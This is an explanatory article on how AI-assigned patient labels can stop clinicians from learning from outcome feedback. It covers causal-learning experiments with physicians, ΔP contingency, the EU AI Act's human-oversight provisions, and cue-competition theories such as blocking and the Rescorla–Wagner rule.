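# How prior AI labels can block human overseers from learning what outcome feedback shows

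## What should outcomes teach an overseer when an AI has already labelled the cases?

In human oversight of AI, a person checks an AI system's output and corrects it where it is wrong. That output is often a category. For example, patient classification has become one of the most common uses of AI in medicine. Software sorts patients by the care they need, or by how well a drug should work for them, and a clinician then decides what to do. An AI label is a category that an AI assigns to a case before anyone makes a decision, and the overseer is the person who decides after seeing the label. Overseers often see later how their cases turned out. This outcome feedback can reveal that the labels are wrong, provided the overseer learns from it. Psychologists who study how people learn about causes have begun to test whether the label interferes with that learning.

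*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reduces this situation to a simple task. A doctor reads about a fictitious illness, Lyndsay syndrome, and an unproven drug still under development. Sixty patients then appear one at a time, thirty labelled "highly sensitive" to the drug and thirty "lowly sensitive". The instructions explain that an AI assigned the labels and that the highly sensitive patients should be more likely to improve with treatment. For each patient, the doctor gives or withholds the drug and immediately sees whether the patient recovered. The doctor has no medical history or test results, and so can learn only from the label, the decision and the outcome.

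The labels are wrong. In one version of the task, 70% of patients recover with the drug and 20% recover without it, whichever label they carry. In the other version, 70% recover with or without the drug. After the last patient, the doctor rates the drug's effectiveness for each label on a scale from 0 to 100.

### Four counts and one subtraction

What the outcomes can teach about the drug as a whole fits into four counts. Suppose a doctor treats half of the sixty patients and the recoveries fall exactly as the first version of the task prescribes:

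| | Recovered | Did not recover | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 21 | 9 | 70% |
| Not treated | 6 | 24 | 20% |

The standard summary of such a table is the contingency, written ΔP. Blanco, Moreno-Fernández and Matute (2020), in *When Success Is Not Enough*, define it as the probability of the outcome when the cause is present minus its probability when the cause is absent:

ΔP = P(O | C) − P(O | not C)

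Here O is recovery and C is the drug, so ΔP = 21/30 − 6/30 = 0.5. The right answer on the doctor's rating scale is therefore 50 for both labels.

In the other version, the drug doesn't work. The treated row still has 21 recoveries and 9 failures, but the untreated row now has the same numbers, so ΔP = 0.7 − 0.7 = 0 and the right rating is zero. A doctor who treated all sixty patients would see seven in ten recover with either drug, and couldn't tell the good one from the useless one without untreated patients to compare. A clinical trial includes untreated patients as its control group, but an overseer sees them only by withholding the drug from someone.

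ΔP measures how strongly two things are associated, and it can mislead about causes when another factor affects both. If doctors gave a drug mainly to their sickest patients, treated people might recover less often than untreated people even though the drug helped. The task avoids this problem because only the drug affects anyone's chance of recovery, but ΔP calculated from real hospital data would need more careful interpretation.

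### The base rate, the effect, and whether the label matters

The untreated row gives the base rate, meaning how often the outcome occurs when nobody acts, which was 20% in the first version of the task and 70% in the second. Someone who underestimates this rate will credit the drug with recoveries that would have happened without it. Psychologists call the resulting belief in an effect that doesn't exist a causal illusion. Vinas and colleagues set the recovery rate of the useless drug at 70% because earlier research had found that high rates encourage the illusion.

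Base rates can also distort judgements of a drug that works. Blanco and colleagues showed 99 internet users a headache diary covering 20 days before a fictitious drug and 20 days on it. Some participants saw headaches fall from 14 days to 8, and others from 8 to 2. ΔP was −0.3 in both cases (negative because the drug prevents the outcome), yet people who saw the rarer headaches rated the drug as more effective. Both groups' own estimates of the two headache rates implied the same contingency, so misreading the diary does not explain the difference. A further experiment suggested that people were judging the improvement relative to the starting rate, and six fewer headache days is a 43% reduction from 14 but a 75% reduction from 8.

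It is hard to call that a mistake. Whether two effects are equal can depend on whether one subtracts or divides the recovery rates, and a patient might reasonably care about either result. The task with the AI labels avoids this problem because both groups of patients have the same recovery rate with the drug and the same rate without it, so the drug's effect is equal by either method.

An effect like this, which is the same size in every case whatever the label, is called a baseline effect. It is 0.5 in the first version of the task and zero in the second. A doctor could learn its size without learning that it is uniform, or the reverse. For example, a doctor could work out that the labels are meaningless and still believe that a useless drug works, or could correctly estimate a good drug's average benefit and still think that most of it goes to the "highly sensitive" patients.

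The pooled table above cannot correct that last error. Imagine that the labels had been accurate, and that 90% of treated patients recovered under one label and 50% under the other, against 20% of untreated patients under both. A doctor who treated half of each group would see 70% of treated patients recover overall and 20% of untreated ones. That is the same pooled result as before, with the same ΔP of 0.5, from a world in which the labels are right. To find out whether the label matters, the doctor needs a separate four-count table for each label. Suppose, then, that the labels are wrong again, and that the doctor leans towards them and treats 20 of the "highly sensitive" patients but only 10 of the others:

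| AI label | Decision | Recovered | Did not recover | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly sensitive | Treated | 14 | 6 | 70% |
| Highly sensitive | Not treated | 2 | 8 | 20% |
| Lowly sensitive | Treated | 7 | 3 | 70% |
| Lowly sensitive | Not treated | 4 | 16 | 20% |

The counts add up to the pooled table, and ΔP is 0.5 for each label. The difference between the labels is one ΔP minus the other:

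(14/20 − 2/10) − (7/10 − 4/20) = 0.5 − 0.5 = 0

Working this out takes eight counts and three subtractions, from patients who arrive one by one in random order. Simply comparing how often patients with each label recover is easier but gives the wrong answer here. Sixteen of the thirty "highly sensitive" patients recovered, compared with eleven of the thirty "lowly sensitive" patients, so the label looks informative. But the gap exists only because the doctor gave a drug that works to more patients in the first group.

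How far sixty patients should move a doctor who began by trusting the AI depends on how large a difference the doctor expected between the labels, and the task's instructions give no figure. Suppose the doctor expected the 90% and 50% of the earlier example. The counts in the table are then about 49 times as probable if the drug works equally well for everyone as if the labels are right. A doctor who started out 90% sure of the labels, and who considered only those two possibilities, should finish about 85% sure that they are worthless. If the doctor instead expected 80% of treated patients to recover under one label and 60% under the other, the same counts favour equality by only about two to one, and the doctor should still be about 80% sure of the labels. A doctor who reasons correctly can therefore keep some trust in a wrong label after sixty outcomes, but should no longer believe in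 a large difference. It is harder to justify believing that the useless drug has a strong effect, since 21 of 30 patients recovered with it and 21 of 30 without it, which all but rules out a true difference of fifty points.

### What the law asks of overseers

Rules on AI rely heavily on people noticing errors of this sort. The clearest example is the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider must supply the system in a way that enables overseers to understand its capacities and limits and to monitor it, with a view to "detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". Overseers must also be able to interpret its output correctly,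 to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to stop the system. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's output.

A person can override a wrong output only after suspecting that it is wrong, and any single case in the task gives very little reason to suspect the label. If a "highly sensitive" patient takes the drug and stays ill, that doesn't show the label is wrong, because three in ten treated patients stay ill anyway. The error shows up only when someone compares recovery rates across many patients, treated and untreated, under both labels. Article 14 does not mention outcome feedback. It requires monitoring in general terms, and a provider could apparently meet much of its wording without ever giving the overseer recovery figures for untreated patients. The legal analysis *Automation bias in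 the AI Act* finds that the Act, because it concentrates on providers, does not adequately address how design and context cause over-reliance.

As of early December 2026, the duty does not yet apply. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* gives the original dates as 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and 2 August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The preamble gives late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities as the reasons. Systems already on the market by the new dates are mostly exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030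 even without such a change.

Even the later date is uncertain for an AI that sorts patients. Medical devices generally belong to the product group, whose date is August 2028. But according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, the European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2025) would stop the AI Act's high-risk requirements from applying to them directly. The proposal is not yet law. The European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on the wider reform on 3 December 2026, as Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reported. On the same day the TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing bodies with an obvious stake in independent testing, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients.

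Whatever legislators decide, an overseer still has to learn from outcomes, and the physicians whom Vinas and colleagues tested struggled to do so. One possible reason is that cues, meaning anything a person can use to predict an outcome, compete with one another. If a label already seems to explain who recovers, people may learn little about the drug's effect across all patients. Expectations may also affect how doctors interpret outcomes, leading them to credit the drug when a "highly sensitive" patient recovers and luck when a "lowly sensitive" one does. A third possibility is that treatment decisions hide the evidence, because a doctor who follows the labels leaves few "highly sensitive" patients untreated and gives the drug to few "lowly sensitive" ones, and so rarely sees the cases that would expose the error.

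## What happened when people worked with wrong labels and saw the outcomes?

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2025), in *The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources*, gave an earlier version of the physicians' task to internet users and students, and did not attribute the labels to an AI. Each of the two papers contains one experiment with a drug that works and one with a drug that doesn't. All four experiments used the sixty-patient task, and the label never affected a patient's chance of recovery.

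| Participants | Source of the labels | Wording of the labels | Recovery with the drug | Recovery without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 internet users (2025) | A classification system, not described as AI | Highly or barely sensitive | 70% | 20% |
| 170 psychology students (2025) | A classification system, not described as AI | Sensitive or non-sensitive | 70% | 70% |
| 105 physicians (2026) | An AI | Highly or lowly sensitive | 70% | 20% |
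| 118 physicians (2026) | An AI | Highly or lowly sensitive | 70% | 70% |

### Lay people with scarce and ample budgets

The 2025 experiments began as research on scarcity. *Scarcity affects cognitive biases* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2023) had found that people who thought money was tight gave a useless drug to fewer patients and ended up believing in it less. Scarcity helped in that case, but the researchers suspected that it would do harm once patients were labeled, because people short of money would save the drug for the "sensitive" patients and never find out that it worked just as well for the others. They predicted that people with plenty of money would treat everyone alike and so learn that the labels were wrong.

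Participants had to heal as many patients as possible while managing a budget efficiently. Some read that the budget was very large and usually left a surplus, while others read that it was tight and usually ran out. With every dose, a bar on the screen shrank by a six-hundredth for the large-budget group and by a sixtieth for the tight-budget group. Even the smaller budget could actually pay for all sixty patients.

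In the experiment with the working drug, the 47 people on the tight budget behaved as predicted. They treated "highly sensitive" patients about as often as the 52 people with ample money did, cut back sharply on treating "barely sensitive" ones, and rated the drug as much less effective for them. The group with ample money treated the two kinds of patient at similar rates, and the small difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.155, above the conventional 0.05 threshold). Yet they still rated the drug as clearly more effective for the "highly sensitive" patients (p < 0.001). Vinas and colleagues had expected equal ratings from this group and called the result surprising.

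The participants had given the drug to many patients with each label and had seen it work equally often for both groups. So their ratings can't have differed simply because they tried the drug on one group and neglected the other. Vinas and colleagues suggest that participants drew on the initial instructions when giving their ratings, perhaps more than on anything they saw afterwards.

Still, the group probably did treat the "highly sensitive" patients slightly more often. The p-value of 0.155 includes a correction for multiple comparisons, and without it would be about 0.04. The average rates and ratings appear only in graphs, but the relative size of the gaps can be worked out from the test statistics. With ample money, the gap in treatment rates was about a sixth as large as with scarce money, but the gap in ratings was about half as large, so a substantial difference in belief remained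 despite the small difference in treatment.

It is also unclear whether equal treatment shows that these participants had learned anything, though Vinas and colleagues think it probably does. Someone with money to spare might give the drug to everyone even while believing that it helps some patients less, because a small chance of benefit is worth a dose that costs very little.

The second experiment fits that simpler explanation but can't confirm it. The drug was useless, and the unfavourable label had changed from "barely sensitive" to "non-sensitive", which gives no reason to treat. This time even the 79 students with ample budgets gave the drug less often to "non-sensitive" patients, as did the 91 with scarce budgets. Both groups rated the drug as more effective for "sensitive" patients, and the gap was again about twice as large when money seemed scarce. The two experiments also differed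 in language, age and recruitment, so it is hard to know which change mattered.

When people choose whom to treat, chance can give some of them a misleading run of outcomes. Vinas and colleagues programmed the task to keep recoveries close to the intended proportions. They then checked the contingencies participants actually experienced and found only small departures from 0.5 and zero, so such runs do not explain the results.

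### Physicians and an AI's labels

For the 2026 experiments, Vinas and colleagues used Prolific, an online survey platform, to recruit people who said they worked as doctors. After removing those who failed attention checks, they had 105 physicians for the working drug, with an average of 13 years of experience, and 118 for the useless one, with an average of about 11. General medicine was the most common specialty in both groups.

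| Drug | AI label | Treatment rate | Mean effectiveness rating | Correct rating (ΔP × 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Highly sensitive | 0.893 | 69.5 | 50 |
| Works | Lowly sensitive | 0.557 | 51 | 50 |
| Useless | Highly sensitive | 0.783 | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless | Lowly sensitive | 0.368 | 47.2 | 0 |

With the working drug, the average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the 30 "lowly sensitive" ones. As a result, six or seven "lowly sensitive" patients per physician stayed ill who would have recovered with treatment, compared with one or two "highly sensitive" patients. Because of the label, most of the harm from leaving patients untreated to test the drug fell on the "lowly sensitive" group.

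The ratings followed the label too. They differed by 18.5 points for the working drug and 20.4 points for the useless one. The correct difference was zero in both cases. Individual physicians varied a great deal around these averages. If the differences followed a bell curve, roughly a quarter of the physicians would have rated the drug the same for both labels or higher for the "lowly sensitive" one. Vinas and colleagues write that most participants did not use the outcomes to override the classification, but they do not report how many did.

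Judging by their ratings, the physicians could not tell an effective drug from an ineffective one, though the paper does not discuss this. Between the two experiments, the drug's true effect fell from 50 points to zero, but the mean ratings fell by only 1.9 points for one label and 3.8 for the other. Chance alone could easily produce changes that small.

The physicians' decisions suggest that they learned something from the outcomes that their ratings did not show. Physicians with the useless drug treated about three fewer "highly sensitive" patients and six fewer "lowly sensitive" ones than physicians with the working drug did, differences too large to put down to chance. The researchers did not assign physicians to the two drugs at random, but they recruited both groups in the same way. The most likely reason for the difference is that physicians with the useless drug noticed untreated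 patients getting better and felt less need to treat.

Vinas and colleagues had also expected the label to have more influence on physicians who liked AI or thought this one reliable. At the end of the experiment with the working drug, they asked the physicians to rate the classification's reliability from 1 to 5 and to complete a 20-item questionnaire on attitudes to AI. The average reliability rating was 3.65, above neutral, even after sixty outcomes in which the labels had been worthless. Neither measure significantly predicted how differently a physician treated the two groups, although positive attitudes (p = 0.07) came closer to the conventional threshold than perceived reliability (p = 0.84). According to the paper, attitudes and perceived reliability did not influence the effectiveness ratings either, but the published tests cover only treatment rates.

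Trust in AI may still play a part. A single question is a crude measure of trust, and a sample of about a hundred can be too small to detect a modest relationship. Vinas and colleagues add that people may hold attitudes that a questionnaire does not pick up. They did not measure trust or attitudes in the experiment with the useless drug, so there is no second test of the relationship.

### What does a rating of 70 mean?

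The favoured patients received an average rating of 69.5 when the drug worked and 67.6 when it didn't. In both experiments, 70% of treated patients recovered. Many physicians may have reported how often the drug seemed to succeed, without subtracting the recoveries that would have happened anyway. Vinas and colleagues do not propose this explanation, and the only evidence for it is that the average ratings are close to the 70% recovery rate.

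The wording of the question may have encouraged such an answer. *Reducing the causal illusion* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2025) gives the question from a version of the task without labels. Participants rated how far the medicine was "effective in curing" the illness, from 0 ("completely ineffective") through 50 ("moderately effective") to 100 ("completely effective"). The wording doesn't indicate that 50 should mean a recovery rate fifty percentage points higher than without treatment, so someone who had just seen seven in ten treated patients recover might well answer 70.

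The ratings for the "lowly sensitive" patients don't fit this reading, because 70% of them also recovered when treated. The table below compares the physicians' ratings with the quantities they might have been reporting. The last row follows from the average treatment rates.

| | Working drug, highly sensitive | Working drug, lowly sensitive | Useless drug, highly sensitive | Useless drug, lowly sensitive |
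|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | 69.5 | 51 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| ΔP × 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Recovery among treated patients | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery among all patients with the label | 65% | 48% | 70% | 70% |

No single row matches all four ratings. In the experiment with the working drug, the ratings come close to the overall recovery rates of 65% and 48%. This weakens the claim that the ratings show trust in the label. The "lowly sensitive" patients got less of a drug that worked, so a physician who reported how well each group had done would have produced much the same gap without believing the AI's classification.

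The useless drug rules out that possibility because withholding it did no harm. Both groups recovered at the same rate, yet the physicians still rated the drug 20 points higher for the "highly sensitive" group. This experiment is therefore better evidence that the label affected beliefs than the one with the working drug.

It is harder to say why the "lowly sensitive" ratings ended up near 50. Some physicians may have started from the success rate and lowered their rating because of the label. Others may have treated few such patients, felt unsure, and picked the middle of the scale. These ratings varied more between physicians than the ratings for the favoured group did, which is consistent with either explanation. Researchers could test this directly by asking physicians to estimate, for each label, how many patients in a hundred would recover with the drug and how many without it. Blanco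 and colleagues asked their participants for such estimates about headaches, but the physician experiments collected only the overall ratings.

Another difficulty is that the scale has no values below zero. Ng, Lee and Lovibond (2023), in *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon*, measured how much this matters. Their participants watched a fictional machine that had a light and sometimes gave electric shocks, and judged whether the light caused the shocks. It didn't, since shocks were equally likely with the light on or off. About half the participants used a scale from "no effect" to "definitely causes", and the rest used one that ran from "definitely prevents" through "no effect" to "definitely causes".

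When the light and the shocks were both common, the average rating was 56.8 on the one-sided scale and 39.3 on the two-sided one. When each occurred half the time, the averages were 43.0 and 17.0. Ng and colleagues give several reasons for the difference. People who think the effect is negative can't say so on a one-sided scale, and the correct answer is at an extreme, which people tend to avoid. Random answers also average 50 on a one-sided scale but zero on a two-sided one. The false belief appeared on both scales, so it is real, but its measured size depends heavily on how researchers ask about it.

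The same experiments give some evidence that people report a success rate. When the light was on most of the time, participants estimated that shocks followed it in 71.5% of cases, close to the true 75%. They estimated 44.8% for when the light was off, far below the true figure, which was also 75%. A physician who has treated most of the "highly sensitive" patients might likewise judge accurately how often patients recover after taking the drug but misjudge how often they recover without it.

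Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that two-sided scales produce lower ratings, but reply that such scales may pull answers towards zero and so understate the illusion. They say they kept the one-sided scale for consistency with earlier research. They also have evidence against carelessness as an explanation, because offering a bonus for accuracy made no detectable difference in one experiment without labels. Just before giving their rating, 87 of the 200 participants learned that they could earn up to £2 extra, minus two pence for every point by which they missed the correct answer.

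The correct rating for a drug that works is open to dispute. ΔP gives 50, but the headache experiments by Blanco and colleagues suggested that people judge a treatment by the share of the problem it removes. In the physicians' task, the working drug cuts the share of patients who stay ill from 80% to 30%, a reduction of 62.5%, so this rule gives 62.5. If 50 is correct, the rating of 51 for the "lowly sensitive" group is almost exactly right, and the error is all in the rating of 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" group. If the correct answer is 62.5, the 69.5 is only a little high and the 51 is too low.

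So the experiments can't show whether the label made physicians overrate the drug for one group or underrate it for the other. The gap between the ratings is more certain, because either rule gives the same answer for both labels. The one-sided scale can't easily explain the gap, since physicians used it for both labels. It may even have narrowed the gap, because in the experiments with the light it raised the weaker belief by 26 points and the stronger one by 17.5. If it affected physicians' ratings in the same way, it would have raised the "lowly sensitive" ratings more.

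### The missing comparisons

None of the four experiments included a group that worked without labels, which matters most for the useless drug. The physicians believed the drug worked, but participants in *Reducing the causal illusion* made the same mistake without seeing any labels, and they also faced a 70% recovery rate with or without treatment. An AI label is therefore not necessary for the mistake, and the physician experiments can't show whether a label makes it worse.

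People do not always make this mistake. In another headache experiment by Blanco and colleagues, 197 participants rated a useless drug far lower than one that worked. They saw equal numbers of days with and without the drug, and answered on a two-sided scale. Repeating the physicians' task with unlabelled patients would show how much of their error came from the label rather than from other parts of the task.

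The experiments also had no condition with correct labels, which limits what we can conclude about learning. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge this in the 2025 paper. Suppose that physicians who saw correct labels and matching outcomes had rated the drug 80 for one group and 40 for the other. The 18.5-point gap under wrong labels would then mean that contradictory outcomes had removed more than half of the difference. If correct labels had also produced an 18.5-point gap, physicians would seem to have learned nothing about the label from the outcomes. Ratings taken before the first patient would have helped too, but the researchers asked for ratings only at the end. The results therefore show that many people finished with a wrong belief about the labels, but not how much their beliefs had changed.

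The effect doesn't require labels from an AI, since the 2025 participants rated the drug by the label without any mention of AI. It is also unknown whether labels from an AI would strengthen or weaken the effect. Comparing the two papers can't settle this, because the physician experiments changed both the participants' profession and the source of the labels, and apparently dropped the budget.

The physicians did not do noticeably better than lay people. The average gap in ratings, divided by its standard deviation to make the experiments comparable, was about 0.7 for the physicians with either drug. For lay people, the test statistics imply about 0.7 with the working drug and 0.4 with the useless one when budgets were ample, and about 1.4 and 0.9 when budgets were scarce. Medical training might have helped while the mention of AI did harm, or neither might have had any effect.

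Separating the two would take an experiment that varies only the source. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, did this with 372 Danish primary care physicians, who made decisions about written cases of urinary tract infection before and after receiving a diagnostic signal. The signal was randomly presented to some physicians as an AI's prediction and to others as the result of a familiar dipstick test, with the same accuracy either way. They studied how physicians weigh a signal, but the same method would work for labels and outcomes. One group would be told that an AI had sorted the patients and another that a panel of specialists had, and both would see the same wrong labels.

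Vinas and colleagues advise caution in applying their results to real medicine. They invented the disease and the drug so that nobody could draw on prior knowledge, but physicians normally use that knowledge to question a classification. Real clinicians can also consult patients' histories and choose from more than two options. The sample may also have affected the results, because most physicians learn to follow established protocols unless they have a strong reason not to. The researchers think specialists with more training in clinical research might have tested the AI's labels more actively.

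Vinas and colleagues also told the physicians nothing about the AI's track record, so the physicians could not know whether anyone had validated it. The researchers think most of the physicians probably assumed someone had, which matters for judging whether their deference was reasonable. The researchers also suspect that physicians would have taken the outcomes more seriously if the instructions had called the AI experimental, but they did not test this.

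## How can one cue stop people learning about another?

When two cues come before the same outcome, people and animals often learn a lot about one and very little about the other. Psychologists call this cue competition, and it is one possible reason the physicians learned so little from sixty outcomes. The idea comes from experiments that didn't involve AI, many of them on rats. Psychologists still disagree about how cue competition works and how reliably it occurs.

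### Kamin's rats and Pavlov's dogs

Leon Kamin, a psychologist at McMaster University, discovered blocking, the best-known form of cue competition, in the 1960s. He first trained hungry rats to press a bar for food (*Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, Kamin, 1967). A noise or a light then came on for three minutes at a time, followed by a half-second electric shock. Rats that expect a shock stop pressing, so Kamin divided the number of presses during the signal by the total number during the signal and the three minutes before it. A ratio of 0.50 means the signal made no difference to pressing, and a ratio near zero means the rats had learned to fear it.

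The experiment tested how much the rats would learn about the light if they already knew that the noise meant a shock. The table gives the median ratio in each group when the light later came on alone.

| Group | First stage | Second stage | Ratio for the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | 16 trials of noise | 8 trials of noise and light together | 0.45 |
| No earlier training | None | 8 trials of noise and light together | 0.05 |
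| Reverse order | 8 trials of noise and light together | 16 trials of noise | 0.25 |
| No light | 24 trials of noise | None | 0.44 |

The blocking group barely reacted to the light, even though they had seen it come before a shock eight times, as often as the group with no earlier training. Their ratio matched that of rats for which the light had never come before a shock. The extra noise trials were not enough to cause this, because the reverse-order group had the same trials in a different order and still feared the light. Their fear was weaker, which Kamin put down to the four extra days before the test. Swapping the noise and the light produced the same pattern.

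The rats did notice the light, contrary to what Kamin had guessed. When the light first joined the noise, the median ratio among 153 rats jumped from 0.02 to 0.15, so the change briefly disturbed them. They also learned a little from that first trial, since they later came to fear the light faster than rats that had never seen it paired with a shock. Rats given only one trial of the light and noise together had the same advantage as rats given eight, so the rats apparently learned nothing from the other seven.

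More training with both signals together didn't help the rats learn about the light either. In *"Attention-like" Processes in Classical Conditioning* (1968), Kamin tripled the number of joint trials to 24, and the ratio for the light stayed at 0.45. The strength of the block depended on how well the rats knew the noise beforehand. After only four noise trials, the block was partial, with a ratio of 0.26.

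In 1984, Anthony Dickinson, David Shanks and John Evenden reported blocking in people playing a video game in which they fired shells at tanks crossing a minefield. Players who had first watched the mines destroy tanks later gave their own shells less credit. The blocked cue was the player's own action, which makes the experiment especially relevant to the drug task. The result also suggests that cue competition can sometimes improve judgement. A physician who had first watched seven in ten patients recover untreated might have given the useless drug less credit.

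Blocking requires one cue to be learned before the other is introduced. In overshadowing, both cues are present from the beginning, and the more noticeable one limits learning about the other. Ivan Pavlov reported in 1927 that dogs trained with a strong and a weak stimulus together often failed to respond to the weak one alone, although dogs could learn about the weak one when it was trained by itself. Kamin suspected that some of these dogs had met the strong stimulus in earlier experiments, which would make this a case of blocking. He tested this by giving inexperienced rats eight trials of the light with a faint 50-decibel noise. The rats came to fear the light (ratio 0.03) but showed little fear of the noise (0.42). A separate group that heard only the faint noise did learn to fear it, though more slowly than other rats learned to fear the light. When the noise was 80 decibels, rats learned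 about both signals.

People show something similar when they judge symptoms. Price and Yates (1993), in *Judgmental overshadowing*, asked participants to predict from two symptoms whether patients had a disease. One symptom was always moderately informative. Participants judged it less closely connected with the disease when the other symptom was a very good predictor than when the other was useless.

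Overshadowing doesn't always happen. Schmidt and De Houwer (2019) list conditions under which other researchers had seen it fade in rats, including longer training, longer signals and a weak contingency between cue and outcome. Weak contingency matters for the physicians' task, where the contingency was 0.5 at best and many outcomes were due to chance.

### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

Kamin concluded that animals learn about a signal only when what follows surprises them. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this idea into an equation, which Qiao (2025), in *Attention as Conditioning*, applies to the memory of certain AI models. For a single cue it is:

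ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

V is the strength of the link between the cue and the outcome, and ΔV is how much that strength changes on one trial. λ is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it doesn't. ΣV is the combined strength of all the cues present, so the part in brackets is the prediction error. The learning rate is α times β, where α depends on how noticeable the cue is and β depends on the outcome.

Suppose the learning rate is 0.3 and cue A appears alone before the outcome. On the first trial nothing predicts the outcome, so the error is 1 and A gains 0.3. On the second trial the error is 0.7 and A gains 0.21, which brings it to 0.51. After ten trials A has reached 0.97.

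Now cue B appears with A, and the same outcome follows. A already predicts the outcome almost perfectly, so the two cues share an error of only 0.03. B can't rise much above 0.01, however many trials follow. Without A's earlier training, the error on the first joint trial would have been 1, each cue would have gained 0.3, and each would have reached 0.5 after ten trials.

A difference in learning rates is enough to produce overshadowing. If cue A's learning rate is 0.3 and cue B's is 0.075, A gains four times as much associative strength as B on every trial where they appear together.

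| Training | Strength of A | Strength of B |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking: ten trials of A, then ten of A with B | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Control: ten trials of A with B | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Overshadowing: ten trials of A with B, A learning four times as fast | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| Control: ten trials of B alone at the slower rate | – | 0.54 |

Qiao derives an exact formula for how much blocking reduces what the cue would otherwise have gained. With a learning rate of r and n earlier trials of A, the reduction is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ, or 97% in this example. The formula doesn't depend on the number of joint trials, which fits Kamin's finding that tripling them made no difference. With only four earlier trials, the reduction is 76%, a partial block like the one in the rats.

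The rule leaves out conscious thought and the way a cue can become more or less interesting with experience. Both omissions have led to rival theories.

### Do people ignore the second cue or reason it away?

Nicholas Mackintosh proposed in 1975 that animals pay more attention to cues that have predicted outcomes well and less to cues that have added nothing. John Kruschke later built models of human learning on the same principle. On this view, people learn to ignore a blocked cue, so they should find it harder to learn about in future. The Rescorla–Wagner rule doesn't predict this difficulty, because it gives a blocked cue a strength near zero, like any new cue.

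Kruschke and Blair, in *Blocking and backward blocking involve learned inattention* (2000), found that people were slower to learn about a cue after another cue had blocked it. Interference between memories could also cause this slowness, but a later experiment that tested both explanations favoured learned inattention. Mutter, Holder and colleagues also cite eye-movement evidence that people look at blocked cues for less time, and that those who look less are slower to learn about them afterwards.

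One of Kamin's less famous experiments is also hard to explain without attention. Rats first learned that the noise meant a shock. Kamin then followed the noise with a shock only when the light was also on. For 16 trials, only the light distinguished safe trials from dangerous ones, but the rats went on fearing the noise whether or not the light was on, and didn't react to the light alone. Rats without the earlier noise training learned the distinction easily, with a ratio of 0.13 for the light.

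The Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts that the rats should have learned much more about the light than they did. Each time the noise came on without a shock, its association with shock should have weakened, allowing the light's association to grow. With a learning rate of 0.3 and eight trials of each kind, the light should have reached an associative strength of about 0.6. Of the rat experiments, this may be the closest to the situation of an overseer whose trusted label has stopped working while a better cue is plainly visible.

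Attention can also produce the opposite of blocking. Collins, Percy and colleagues, in *Integrating Advice and Experience* (2011), give the example of someone who learns that a skin rash means one disease, then meets patients with a rash and muscle aches who turn out to have a different one. The muscle aches get extra attention because they change what the rash means. Psychologists call this highlighting. In the usual test, people see a symptom that belongs only to the first disease together with one that belongs only to the second, and they tend to choose the second disease. Kruschke made the two diseases equally common over the whole experiment, so the preference doesn't come from how often each occurred. Collins and colleagues point out that existing learning models without attention do not predict this preference.

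Kruschke's explanation is that people first expect the earlier disease, find out they are wrong, and shift their attention to avoid repeating the mistake. Dome and Wills (2026), in *Errorless Irrationality*, tested whether those mistakes are necessary. They used the inverse base-rate effect, which is closely related to highlighting, but the second disease is also rarer. Participants read descriptions of patients that gave the symptoms and the disease in the same sentence, so they were never asked to predict the disease and never corrected. When given the conflicting pair of symptoms, the 125 participants in the analysis still chose the rare disease 67% of the time. Because people might have been making silent predictions as they read, a second experiment replaced the symptoms and diseases with geometric shapes to memorise. Participants in that experiment chose the rare option 73% of the time.

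So the bias doesn't depend on anyone telling people they are wrong. It may still depend on errors people generate for themselves, as it does in Dome and Wills's model. For overseers, the result is a reason to doubt that someone's attention to a cue depends only on the outcomes they have seen.

Jan De Houwer, Peter Lovibond and Michael Waldmann have argued that people often reach the blocking result by reasoning. If shrimp causes an allergic reaction, and shrimp with peanuts causes the same reaction, the peanuts seem to add nothing. That conclusion is sound only if a second allergy would have made the reaction worse. If the reaction was already as bad as it could be, or if any allergy produces the same reaction, no one can tell from the meal whether the person is also allergic to peanuts.

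This account predicts that blocking depends on what people believe about how causes combine. Lovibond and colleagues found in 2003 that participants showed more blocking if they had first been taught that two allergenic foods together cause a stronger reaction than either does alone. De Houwer, Tom Beckers and Steven Glautier reported in 2002 that blocking was also stronger when the outcome was clearly below its maximum. Waldmann and Keith Holyoak found in 1992 that people showed blocking when the cues were possible causes of an outcome, but not when the same cues were its possible effects. The basic Rescorla–Wagner rule cannot represent these differences.

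*Excessive teleological thinking is driven by aberrant associations* (2023) reports a less clear result from a food-allergy task with 200 people. The average allergy estimate for blocked foods was 0.51 when effects added up and 0.59 when they didn't. The difference was in the predicted direction but could be due to chance (p = 0.136).

This kind of reasoning can also leave people unsure about a cue rather than convinced that it does nothing. *Ketamine Effects on Memory Reconsolidation Favor a Learning Model of Delusions* (2013) reports another food-allergy experiment, in which the 17 participants were less likely to predict an allergy after a blocked food and less confident in their predictions. That is a sensible response, because they had only seen the food alongside a known allergen. Likewise, an overseer who says that a drug probably does little for some group may mean that the outcomes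 never gave a clear answer.

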